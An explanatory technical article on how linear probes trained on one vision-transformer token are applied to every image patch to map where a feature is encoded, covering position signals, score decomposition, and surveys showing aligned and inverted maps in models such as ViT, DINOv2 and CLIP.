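# Applying a probe trained on one token to every image patch to find where a feature is encoded

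## Image patches, tokens and linear probes

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. It represents each patch as a vector of numbers, called a token, which it updates layer by layer. To find out what a token contains, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the image from the token, while the network itself stays fixed. Some then apply a probe trained on one token to all the others and interpret the scores as a map of where the network encodes the property. Whether that interpretation is right depends on how information gets into a token.

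### From pixels to tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard design. The model cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into non-overlapping squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. (In general, an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels with patches of side $P$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches.) Each patch has 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. The model multiplies this list of numbers by a matrix $E$, learned in training and shared by all patches. The product is the patch's token, a vector of $D$ entries. In ViT-B, the "Base" size, $D$ is also 768, and the network has 12 layers.

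At this stage a token depends on its own 256 pixels and on nothing else in the photograph. That changes in the first layer. Each layer has two steps:

$$z' = \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z, \qquad z_{\text{next}} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) + z'$$

Here $z$ stands for all the tokens together, and LN is a normalisation that rescales each token. The MLP is a small two-layer network applied to each token separately with the same weights, so only attention moves information between tokens.

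Attention works as follows. From each token $i$ the model computes three shorter vectors by matrix multiplication: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$, turns the results into positive weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average the values:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{D_h})}, \qquad \mathrm{out}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

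$D_h$ is the number of entries in the query vector. Each layer of ViT-B runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head uses vectors of 64 entries. The layer then joins the heads' outputs and projects the result to a vector of 768 entries.

These formulas don't limit the distance between $i$ and $j$. Even in the first layer, a patch of grass in the top right corner can give most of its weight to a patch on the dog's nose, at the other end of the picture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance between patches in trained models, weighted by attention, and found that some heads in the lowest layers drew on most of the image while others stayed close to their own patch.

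The grass token can still be matched to the grass patch after the last layer because the standard design never reorders or merges tokens. Attention returns one output for each token, and the model adds that output to the token whose query produced it. The final vector in place 87 is therefore the vector that started there, plus everything that twelve rounds of attention and MLP have added to it. Counting from zero, patch token $i$ sits in row $\lfloor i/14 \rfloor$ and column $i \bmod 14$ of the patch grid. The code in *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022) uses this rule to measure distances between patches.

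The additions also help to preserve the original content, which remains as one term of the sum unless later updates cancel it. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared tokens in the last layer with the pixels of every patch. Tokens from the interior of the image most resembled their own patch, while tokens from the edge also resembled other edge patches. When the same group trained models without the "$+\,z$" terms in one layer, the representations before and after that layer had little in common. But a vector's place in the grid only shows which patch it started from, so how much of its later content came from that patch has to be measured.

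### Two ways of supplying position

Attention by itself ignores order. Shuffling the 196 tokens would reorder the outputs without changing their values, so the model could not distinguish a photograph from a scrambled copy. Designers therefore supply position information separately. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested a ViT-B on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fitting its classifier on five examples per class. It reached 61.4% accuracy without position information and about 64% with it, with almost no difference between the several schemes they tried.

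The original scheme adds a vector to each token, once, before the first layer:

$$z_i = E x_i + p_i$$

where $x_i$ is the list of pixel values and $p_i$ is a vector that the model has learned for place $i$. The patch in row 3, column 5 gets the same $p_i$ in every image. From then on position is simply part of the token, mixed in with whatever the patch shows.

Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which adds nothing to the tokens. Inside every attention layer, the model pairs up the entries of each query and key, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the patch's row or column. Heo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*, give the algebra. For one pair of entries, written as complex numbers, and for positions $n$ and $m$ along one axis, the comparison of query and key becomes

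$$\mathrm{Re}\left(q_n\, \bar{k}_m\, e^{i(n-m)\theta}\right)$$

Only the offset $n-m$ appears, so the attention weight can depend on the distance and direction between two patches, but not directly on where either one is. The values $v_j$ are not rotated, so position affects each token's weight in the average but not the value being averaged.

Tokens in a rotary model do carry a position signal. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* by comparing four rotary models with four that add position vectors. Neighbouring patches tend to look alike, so a probe could appear to read position when it is reading only content. To rule this out, they shuffled the patch contents among the tokens and left the position information in place. In a standard ViT-B with added vectors, a linear probe then identified a token's exact cell, out of 196, in 99.7%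 of cases, against 0.5% by chance. In the rotary models, the position signal was absent at the input, and attention built it up over the first few layers. After four layers, probes for row and column were right for 95–100% of patches at the border of the image and 14–56% of those inside, against 7% by chance. The border matters because offsets between patches don't determine absolute location without a reference point, which the edge of the image provides.

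For probing, the two schemes therefore differ in how early position information appears in the patch tokens and how strong it is. A probe fitted on these tokens can use the patch's position as well as what the image shows, starting at the input with added vectors and in the early layers with rotations.

### Where the model reads its answer

A classifier has to turn 196 tokens into one answer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues put an extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence. It starts from a learned vector rather than from a patch, passes through the same layers as the patch tokens, and collects content from them by attention. The output head, the small classifier at the end of the network, takes only the final state of the class token as input. The patch tokens' states after the last layer therefore cannot affect the answer, because no attention step remains to carry anything from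 them to the class token.

Other models have no class token and average the final patch tokens instead. Dosovitskiy and colleagues at first got very poor results this way, then traced the problem to the learning rate; once they had adjusted it, the two designs performed about equally well. With averaging, every patch token feeds the answer directly. If the head is linear, with weights $w$ and offset $b$ for some class, then

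$$w \cdot \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i\Big) + b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left(w \cdot z_i + b\right)$$

so the score of the image is exactly the mean of the scores of its tokens. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) relies on the same structure to draw heat maps of the evidence for a class.

*Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) combines both, classifying images from the class token concatenated with the patch average. SigLIP 2, a widely used model, has no class token, so the paper instead uses the output of an attention step that pools the patches. Some models also have registers, which, like the class token, don't correspond to any patch. Getting a 14 by 14 grid requires removing all such tokens first.

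A vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, consists of a vision transformer, a small connecting network and a language model. The connector converts the patch tokens to the vector length that the language model uses, and often reduces their number. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches and averages it down to 16 by 16, so each of the 256 resulting tokens covers sixteen patches. Alibaba's Qwen models combine squares of two by two patches, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A map drawn on these merged tokens is coarser than the patch grid.

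The language model then receives these visual tokens in its input, alongside the tokens of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) compares the visual tokens to the embedding of any other token. The language model's layers process the whole sequence, and the next word comes from the vector $h$ at the last position. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) gives the score of each word $t$ in the vocabulary as $w_t \cdot h$, where $w_t$ is that word's vector. The language model can draw on any visual token, including one that shows only lawn, because the image doesn't have to pass through a class token first. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three levels of its vision transformer and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. Its vision transformer encodes position with both added vectors and rotations.

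### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the tool and likened it to a thermometer: one can insert it anywhere in a network without disturbing the network. Given a token $h$ from some layer, the probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

$W$ has one row of weights per class, $b$ has one offset per class, and the softmax converts the resulting scores to probabilities. For a yes-or-no property such as "the image contains a dog", a single score $s = w \cdot h + b$ is enough, with positive meaning yes and negative meaning no. For ViT-B, this probe has 769 trainable parameters, compared with about 86 million parameters in the network.

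To fit the probe, a researcher runs the frozen network on labelled images, stores the chosen token from the chosen layer, and adjusts $W$ and $b$ to match the predictions to the labels as closely as possible. The problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Raghu and colleagues used a variant, least-squares regression onto targets of $+1$ and $-1$, which has a closed-form solution. The target can also be a quantity. For example, *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) fits a linear decoder that predicts the colour, edges and texture of a patch from its own token.

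Probe accuracy should be reported on held-out images, which were not used to fit the probe. Accuracy on the training images can be worthless, because a yes-or-no probe in 768 dimensions can fit any labels, even random ones, on almost any set of 769 tokens. All tokens from one image should go in the same split, because they share content. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on object tokens from 90 images and tested them on 30 others.

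Even held-out accuracy needs a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low, which we can't tell from the score alone. One baseline is guessing, and another, often much stronger, is a probe on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio found that in a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random weights already cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

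A property is decodable from a token if a probe can recover it there, on held-out images, better than such baselines. For a linear probe, this means that tokens with and without the property differ along some direction in the vector space. A linear probe's success therefore depends on how the information is laid out, and its failure does not show that the information is missing. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person could not quickly recognise the lion from them. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports a similar case in mPLUG-Owl, a vision-language model. A linear probe did poorly at reading objects and their typical colours from the model's vision transformer, but much of this information was readable in the layers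 of the language model. Since the language model receives the image only through the vision transformer, information about the object must have passed through in a form that the first probe could not use.

A probe's success is also limited evidence, because the probe may pick up information that the network never uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, using 100 synthetic images for each count from one to ten and holding out a quarter of them. In the last layers, a probe on a single object token could predict the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing such tokens with those from an image with a different count left the model's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes on object tokens did worse, but replacing those tokens changed the answer.

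The counting model also shows that decoding a feature from a token reveals little about where the information came from. A token whose patch contains one black square cannot have got the total from its own pixels, so attention must have brought it in from elsewhere in the image. The probe's accuracy does not show which patches it came from.

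## How a probe from one token becomes a map of the image

All tokens in a layer have the same number of entries, so a probe trained on one token can also score any other. The token, or small set of tokens, used for training is called the source token. A probe applied without retraining to tokens other than its source token is called a transferred probe. Its scores, arranged on the patch grid, form a probe map.

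### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to find where ViT-B encodes that a photograph contains a dog.

1. Choose the feature ("contains a dog"), a layer and a source token.
2. Run the model on labelled images, store the source token of each, and fit the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ to the labels. Check the accuracy on held-out images.
3. Run the model on a new image and compute $s_i = w \cdot h_i + b$ for the token $h_i$ at every position $i$ in the same layer, keeping $w$ and $b$ fixed.
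4. Leave out the class token and any registers, and arrange the other 196 scores in 14 rows of 14.
5. Rescale the scores to a range of colours, or mark only those above a threshold.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph and lay it on top.

Once the model has run, computing the map takes only 196 dot products. The choice of layer and the treatment of the scores can both change the map.

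When a classifier uses only the class token, training does not shape the final patch tokens. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) therefore take the patch tokens from one layer earlier in such models. For DINOv2, a widely used model trained without labels, they use the last layer because the model's classifier also uses the mean of the final patch tokens. If the probe is the model's own output head, the tokens must first pass through the normalisation that precedes the head, since the head's weights suit only normalised vectors.

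A common way to rescale the scores is to set the lowest in the image to 0 and the highest to 1. Every map then has a patch at full brightness, even if the photograph has no dog in it. Thresholding the raw scores avoids this, but there is no obvious threshold to use. Zero is the natural choice for the source token because $b$ was fitted to that token, but it may be wrong for all the others.

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared the scores of tokens that show a concept with a threshold that only 2% of tokens from images without the concept exceed. On OpenSurfaces, a set of photographs with labelled surfaces, only about 40% of the tokens showing a concept exceeded this threshold, even at the best layer. Yet most images containing the concept had at least one token above it. A strict threshold can therefore detect wood in a room but leave most of a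 wooden floor unmarked, while a looser one also marks background.

### Object patches, the class token or an average

Researchers have trained probes on three main kinds of input: the mean of the patch tokens that overlap a target object, the model's summary token, and the mean of all patch tokens. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) trains separate classifiers on all three. It treats the target-object mean only as an upper bound for diagnosis, because someone has to mark the target region in advance.

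Cui and colleagues trained their probes on object patches. Each image held three objects in a row or a column, and the probe classified an object's token by its position in that order. In Qwen2-VL-7B, one of their models, the image becomes a grid of 12 by 12 tokens, and each object in the synthetic images covers four tokens. The other 132 tokens are background, which the probe was not trained on. When the group applied the probe to the background tokens, its predictions formed stripes in line with the objects. The probe has no class for "no object here", so it assigns every background patch to one of the three positions.

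A probe trained on the class token needs labels only for whole images. Often no new probe is needed, because the model's own output head was already trained on the class token. A class-token readout applies that head to the patch tokens. For CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, a patch's score is the cosine similarity between its token, after the model's final projection, and the vector for a text such as "a photo of a dog".

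Class tokens differ systematically from patch tokens, which complicates applying a probe trained on one to the other. According to *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026), vision transformers tend to separate the two in the normalisation before attention. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, decomposed DINOv2's tokens into 32,000 directions and found one that was active only on the class token, in every image. If the probe's weight vector $w$ has a component along such a direction, the class token's score includes a constant amount that no patch token has, and the bias $b$ compensates for it. This shifts all patch scores by the same amount, which preserves their ranking but makes a threshold of zero meaningless.

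An average of all patches has a different weakness. For a linear probe, the score of the average is the average of the scores, so the fitting constrains only their total. Four patches with scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0 give the same answer for the image as four with 1, 1, 1 and 1, or as −2, 2, 2 and 2. Nothing in the training favours the arrangement with the evidence on the object. (Class activation mapping, an older heat-map method for convolutional networks, rests on the same identity.)

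Averaging over tokens also dilutes the signal from small objects. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, Goldberg and colleagues detected concepts best from an image's highest-scoring token, with an F1 of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. They got 0.67 from the mean over tokens and 0.57 from the class token.

### The shared-direction assumption

Comparing scores across patches makes sense only if the model encodes the feature along the same direction at every position. Suppose that the token at position $i$ contains an amount $a_i$ of the feature along a direction $v_i$, and call everything else in the token $u_i$. Then

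$$s_i = a_i\,(w \cdot v_i) + w \cdot u_i + b$$

The scores rank the patches by $a_i$ if $w \cdot v_i$ is the same positive number everywhere and $w \cdot u_i$ doesn't vary between patches. Where $w \cdot v_i$ is zero, the score doesn't depend on how much of the feature the token contains. Where it is negative, tokens with more of the feature get lower scores.

A shared direction is plausible because the patch embedding and the MLP use the same weights at every position. Attention can also preserve a direction. Goldberg and colleagues found that every model they studied had, for every concept, heads that read the concept along one direction and write it back at least partly along the same one.

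Other heads need not do this. Attention passes information through the value matrix and then the output projection, which can change the direction that encodes it. Information about a dog may therefore lie along one direction in the patch tokens and another in the class token. A probe trained on the class token would then detect little in the patches, even though the information came from them.

A direction can also depend on location. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with convolutional networks and fitted concept vectors to examples with stripes on only one side of the image. The vectors represented "stripes on the left" or "stripes on the right" instead of stripes in general. Each vector covers a whole layer, with separate weights for each location. A transferred probe lacks these separate weights, but if all its training objects were on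 the left, it could still learn to detect "object on the left" by using the position signal in the patch tokens.

### Two alternatives to transfer

One way to drop the assumption is to fit a new probe at each position. Hannan, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Beyond Redundancy*, did this at every layer of Molmo, a vision-language model. Their synthetic images showed 1 to 200 coloured shapes on a white background, and they trained the probes to predict properties of the whole image, such as the number of shapes. Probes at almost every position predicted the count well. A transferred probe could have missed this if the direction for the count changed between positions. However, these probes were small networks with two hidden layers, so linear probes may be unable to recover some of what they found.

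This design needs only one label per image, a count that serves all positions. But each probe gets only one training token per image. ViT-B has 196 positions and 12 layers, so the design takes 2,352 probes, and even a linear one needs well over 769 images to avoid memorising the labels. The result is a map of accuracy over many images. It can't show where the dog is in one photograph, because each position has its own weights and the scores of two patches are not on a common scale.

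In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) used one set of weights per layer but fitted it on all positions at once. They used datasets with labelled outlines, including ADE20K, which has 150 classes. A 336 by 336 pixel image split into 14 by 14 pixel patches gives 576 labelled tokens, so this method needs fewer images, but people have to outline the objects in each one. In the best layer of a model built on SigLIP, the predicted and true regions overlapped by an average of 41% across classes (the shared area divided by the combined area). This is decent evidence that useful directions are shared across positions, but it doesn't show that a probe fitted on a class token would find them.

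Mask-trained probes also learn from background patches in images that contain the object, which a class token can't supply. If attention has carried information about a dog into the lawn patches, they are still labelled "grass", so training favours weights that ignore this information and pick out the patches that show the dog. Goldberg and colleagues instead took their comparison tokens only from images without the concept, because attention may leak it into the background. With negatives only from other images, a probe can respond to any token that carries information about a dog, including patches that don't show one.

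| Design | Labels needed | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred probe | One per image; also the object's location if its patches are the source | Tokens that encode the feature as the source token does | The feature along another direction |
| One probe per position (Hannan and colleagues) | One per image, for many images | Information in a different form at each position | The object's place in a particular image |
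| One probe on all positions (Wu and colleagues) | An outline of every object | The best shared direction for separating objects from background | Information about the object in background tokens |

### Four contributions to a score

Even with a shared direction, the rest of the token can distort the map. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the tokens of language models into four parts by taking averages. The same split for a patch token is

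$$h_i = \mu + \pi_i + c_i + g$$

Here $\mu$ is the common mean over all images and positions. The position signal $\pi_i$ is the mean over images at position $i$, minus $\mu$. The image-wide content $g$ is the mean over the patches of this image, minus $\mu$, and the local content $c_i$ is whatever remains. Because the probe is linear, its score splits in the same way:

$$s_i = (w \cdot \mu + b) + w \cdot \pi_i + w \cdot c_i + w \cdot g$$

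An example image has four patches, with the object in the second. The constant $w \cdot \mu + b$ is −1.5, the local contributions are 0, 2, 0.5 and 0, the image-wide contribution is 1, and position contributes nothing. Only the object's patch scores above zero. The table also shows how the scores change when the image-wide or position contribution grows, and the scores after subtracting the image's mean.

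| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 (object) | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Image-wide contribution raised to 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either of these, minus the image's mean | −0.625 | 1.375 | −0.125 | −0.625 |
| Original, plus a position contribution of 3 at patch 4 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| The same, minus the image's mean | −1.375 | 0.625 | −0.875 | 1.625 |

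Raising the image-wide part to 2 makes every score positive, so a threshold of zero would mark the whole image as object. Subtracting the mean score removes the image-wide part completely but doesn't correct for the position contribution, so patch 4 still has the highest score even though it shows no part of the object.

The subtraction also erases any evidence that all the patches carry information about the object, which may be what a researcher wants to know. If the object filled all four patches, with a local contribution of 2 in each, every score would be the same and the corrected map would be zero everywhere. In an image with no object, where the local contributions are 0, 0, 0.3 and 0 and the image-wide contribution is 0, patch 3 ends up slightly above the rest. Rescaling the map to the range from 0 to 1 then makes that patch as bright as the real object.

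In this example, "local" means content from the patch's own pixels. Averaging can't separate local from image-wide content exactly, because it would include the mean of the four local contributions, 0.625, in the image-wide part.

A different correction removes the position signal by subtracting from each score the mean score at that position over many images. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) applies this idea to the tokens themselves, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Linear probes predicted a patch's position from the raw tokens almost perfectly in early layers and with about 20% accuracy in the deepest. After the subtraction, they did no better than chance. This drop is almost guaranteed, since a linear probe relies on differences between the means at each position, and position may still be encoded in a non-linear form. If dogs usually stand near the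 centre of photographs, the correction also removes some of the real evidence for them there.

A probe won't necessarily learn to ignore position. The class token always sits in the same place, and averaging all the patches cancels their position signals. Either way, position never varies during fitting, so the fitting doesn't push the probe's weight on it towards zero. How much position then disturbs the map depends on how much the position signal overlaps with the directions that carry content. Song and Zhong found an average cosine similarity between the position and context parts of only about 0.05 in the language model GPT-2, and between 0.19 and 0.32 in Llama 2, depending on the texts.

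### What a high or low score can mean

A patch with a high score may

- show the feature, as the map suggests;
- show something similar, or something that often accompanies it. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, Goldberg and colleagues found that the directions for "animal" and "person" both highlighted the dog's region, though there was no person in the picture;
- show nothing relevant, while its token contains information about the object that attention brought in from other patches;
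- lie where the position signal happens to point along $w$;
- belong to the surroundings of an object, in a model that marks them as such.

Fel and colleagues found the last case in DINOv2. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three directions that mattered most to the classifier was active nearly everywhere except on the animal. This activation vanished when they removed the animal from the image, so the direction was not a detector of grass or sky. They call these directions "Elsewhere" concepts. A probe that gives weight to one of them will score the background high because the image contains a rabbit.

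A low score is also hard to interpret. The feature may be absent from the patch, or the token may encode it along another direction or in a form that no linear probe can read. The offset $b$ may suit the class token but not the patches, or the position signal may lower the score. The token may also have lacked context. In the language-model part of many vision-language models, each image token can attend only to those before it, so the top-left patch gets no information from the rest of the image and may appear dark in the map for that reason. When Wu and colleagues trained a CLIP-based model in which image tokens could attend to later image tokens as well as earlier ones, probe accuracy at that patch was 14 percentage points higher.

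### Where information is stored and where it came from

A probe map shows which tokens contain the information, but doesn't trace it back to the pixels. *SAP-ViT* (2026) describes a classifier for medical images that separates these two problems. The model computes its prediction from the final patch tokens, and another module maps the result back to the input.

The direct way to find the origin of a score is to change the pixels. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) divides an image into a grid of squares, blacks out one square at a time, and recomputes the model's score for a concept. It then highlights the square whose removal leaves the lowest score. The same test works for the score of a single token. If $x^{(j)}$ is the image $x$ with patch $j$ blacked out, then

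$$\Delta_{ij} = s_i(x) - s_i(x^{(j)})$$

measures how much the score at token $i$ depends on the pixels of patch $j$. The first index says where the information is stored, and the second where it came from. For ViT-B this takes 197 runs of the model and gives 38,416 numbers per image, while a probe map takes one run and gives 196.

In the four-patch example, suppose the image-wide contribution of 1 came entirely from the object. Blacking out patch 2 removes both that contribution and the patch's local contribution of 2, so the scores fall to −1.5, −1.5, −1 and −1.5. Patches 1, 3 and 4 each lose 1 point although their own pixels are unchanged.

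Fel and colleagues made both a token map and a masking map for their "Elsewhere" concepts. The token map covers the area around the rabbit, while the masking map highlights the rabbit itself. Someone who mistook the token map for the masking map would conclude that the model recognises rabbits by the grass around them.

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a ViT-B trained on ImageNet. The paper scored patches by how strongly their tokens correspond to the class token, and most of the highest-scoring patches were background. Masking more than half of the input patches, highest-scoring first, did not reduce accuracy and could raise it slightly. The paper infers that information about the foreground had moved into the background tokens. The masking result alone supports only the weaker claim that the model could classify the images without those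 pixels. It doesn't show what the tokens contained.

Masking can mislead too. Photographs with black squares are unlike those the model trained on, so a score may fall because the input looks strange. Masking can also miss patches that contain the feature when the evidence is redundant. If either of a dog's ears is enough to keep the score up, blacking out one changes little, and the masking map shows neither. Blacking out groups of patches together would reveal this, but it would require many more runs.

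## Surveys of pretrained models: class-token readouts compared with object outlines

A probe map takes one run of the model, so researchers can make maps for thousands of photographs. Where people have outlined the objects by hand, researchers can count how often the high scores fall on the object. Most of these surveys use class-token readouts, which need no new training.

### The class head applied to every patch

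Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, adapted the logit lens, a technique from language model research that applies the output head to an intermediate token to get a ranking of words. They studied seven vision transformers, applying each model's class head to every patch token after every layer. The images were five photographs per class from ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet with outlined objects. For each token they ranked the classes by score and recorded whether the correct one came first.

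After the last layer of ViT-B/32, which uses 32-by-32-pixel patches, the correct class ranked first for 60.7% of patch tokens. The rate was 71.9% on the object and 56.2% in the background. The correct class also ranked high for tokens on the object in earlier layers.

The group then tested where this information came from. Blocking attention between patches cut the overall rate from 60.7% to 0.1%, so a patch's own pixels were almost never enough, though the model was also not trained to work without exchange between patches. When the object's tokens were removed from the input, the correct class still ranked first for 38.7% of background tokens. Attention couldn't have carried information from the missing tokens, so these scores must come mainly from the surroundings in which the class usually appears. Removing the background instead lowered the rate on the object from 71.9% to 44.7%.

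Vilas and colleagues concluded that patch tokens gradually build up a representation of the class, and that their method can identify the parts of an image that are important for classification. The evidence for the second claim is less direct. They removed patches in order of importance and measured the model's accuracy, and their ranking predicted the effect better than linear probes did. But that ranking came from gradients, which estimate how much the class token would gain by attending more to each patch, so the test doesn't show that the readout's own scores identify the important patches.

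### Object scores against background scores

Ranking the classes at one token is also different from making a map, which compares the score of one class across tokens. A background token can put "dog" first and still have a lower dog score than the dog's nose, or a higher one. Schaffer and colleagues measured this comparison directly. If $M$ is the set of patches with more than half their pixels inside the object's outline, then

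$$S_{\text{obj}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} s_i, \qquad S_{\text{bg}} = \frac{1}{N-|M|}\sum_{i \notin M} s_i$$

are the mean scores of the object and the background for the correct class. The fraction of images in which $S_{\text{obj}}$ is greater than $S_{\text{bg}}$ is called $A$. The group computed it on PartImageNet++, a large set of ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. They call a model aligned if $A$ is at least 66.7%, inverted if it is below 33.3%, and unexplainable in between. These cut-offs simply divide the scale into three equal parts.

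| Model | Training | $A$ at the main layer | $A$ at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Classification | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | Without labels, head added later | 63.5% | 63.5% (same layer) |
| DeiT-S/16 | Classification | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| CLIP-B/16 | Matching images with captions | 2.0% | 14.3% |
| SigLIP-B/32 | Matching images with captions | 22.5% | 14.6% |

The main layer is the second-to-last one, or the last one for DINOv2. Choosing between these two layers makes little difference, since every model that the group checked at both stayed in the same category. In the early layers of ViT-B/16 and CLIP, however, object and background scores are about equal. The gap between them grows gradually in later layers, in opposite directions in the two models.

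Of the 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. Two of the inverted models were trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. The other two were the smaller DeiT models. DeiT-B/16, the largest, had an $A$ of 92.2%, so models from the same family can give opposite maps. The inverted DeiT-S/16 classified 90.6% of the photographs correctly, close to the 91.2% for ViT-B/16, so accuracy does not show whether a model's map is inverted.

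Four of the seven models in the earlier study by Vilas and colleagues were standard classifiers of types for which Schaffer and colleagues found an $A$ above 97%. Including the smaller DeiT models might have led to a different view of the method.

$A$ counts images and ignores the size of the difference, so a middling value can mean either that the scores are unrelated to the outline in every image or that they follow it in some images and reverse it in others. DINOv2-L/14 shows some of the second pattern. In its last layer, the maps were aligned for objects other than animals and unexplainable for animals. One layer earlier, they were unexplainable for other objects and inverted for animals. An average over all classes would therefore be a poor guide to this model's map of an animal such as a rabbit.

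### Token length, registers and separately trained heads

The inversion in the four classifiers comes from the direction of the tokens, not their length. Length could have mattered because a score $w \cdot h$ grows in size with the length of $h$, and these classifiers mostly gave negative scores. Longer tokens on the object would then have scored lower even if they pointed in the same direction as the others. Schaffer and colleagues tested this by replacing the scores with cosine similarities, which ignore length. $A$ changed from 1.4% to 1.3% for DeiT-S/16, and by no more than two percentage points for the other three. The object and background tokens also had similar lengths.

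Registers don't explain the results either. Adding them raised $A$ from 75.6% to 96.8% in DINOv2-g/14, the largest DINOv2 model, but lowered it from 63.5% to 41.1% in DINOv2-L/14.

Schaffer and colleagues distinguish their method, which uses the model's own head, from training a separate probe. In most of their models, the head and the network were trained together. A probe fitted to the class token later will have different weights, so the values of $A$ in the table may not apply to it.

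DINOv2's classification head is close to a separate probe, because it is a linear layer trained on top of the finished network. To apply this head to patches, the group put each patch token in the class token's place and left the mean of the patch tokens unchanged. They then froze the network and trained an ordinary linear probe on the class token alone. All eight DINOv2 models stayed in the same category, and $A$ changed by at most 5.1 points. With this probe, $A$ was 97.2% for the smallest model and 65.0% for DINOv2-L/14, although the larger model classified more accurately. So for transferred probes too, high accuracy on the source token doesn't guarantee a map that follows the object.

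### CLIP's inverted maps

All 41 image-and-caption models in the survey were inverted. An $A$ of 2% is about as far from chance as one of 98%, so these models' patch scores contain much information about the object's outline, but with the opposite sign.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, had already shown this in a simple way. They made class-token readouts from CLIP and rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1. With CLIP-B/16 on Pascal VOC, a set of outlined everyday photographs, the object scored on average 0.19 lower than the background. When they reversed the map, replacing each score $m$ with $1-m$, its overlap with the outlines rose from 17.5% to 36.3%. (Both figures are generous, because the group chose the threshold for each image that best fitted the outline.)

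They explained this by the way CLIP combines an image's tokens into a single vector. To test the explanation, they froze the network and trained new projections for images and texts on three million captioned pictures, changing only the method of combination. With attention pooling, the method they attribute to CLIP, the object scored 0.14 below the background. It scored 0.04 below with a plain average and 0.17 above with the maximum over all patches, taken separately for each entry of the vector. The sign of a map can therefore depend on how the readout was trained, even if the patch tokens never change, and the same problem applies to any transferred probe.

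A year later, in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) again found lower scores on the object, by 0.10 to 0.28, for five CLIP models on four datasets. This time they attributed the result to attention. Two of the five models were convolutional networks with an attention step only at the end. In the transformers, the highest-scoring token gave much of its attention to regions showing something else, which the group traced to the separate weights for queries, keys and values.

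They treat the inversion as a defect and correct it with CLIP Surgery, a method that needs no training. It computes attention weights by comparing the tokens' value vectors with each other, so each token draws mostly on tokens that resemble it. For CLIP-B/16 on another dataset with object outlines, changing only the last layer this way raised the difference between object and background scores from −0.17 to +0.29. The full method applies the change to all the later layers, in a parallel path that omits the MLPs, and subtracts the part of the scores that all classes share.

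Schaffer and colleagues argue that inverted maps do not need repair, because the training task permits them. CLIP's training only rewards a good match between the whole image and its caption, and they see no reason why the patch scores should follow the object. They prove that equally accurate models can give aligned or inverted maps.

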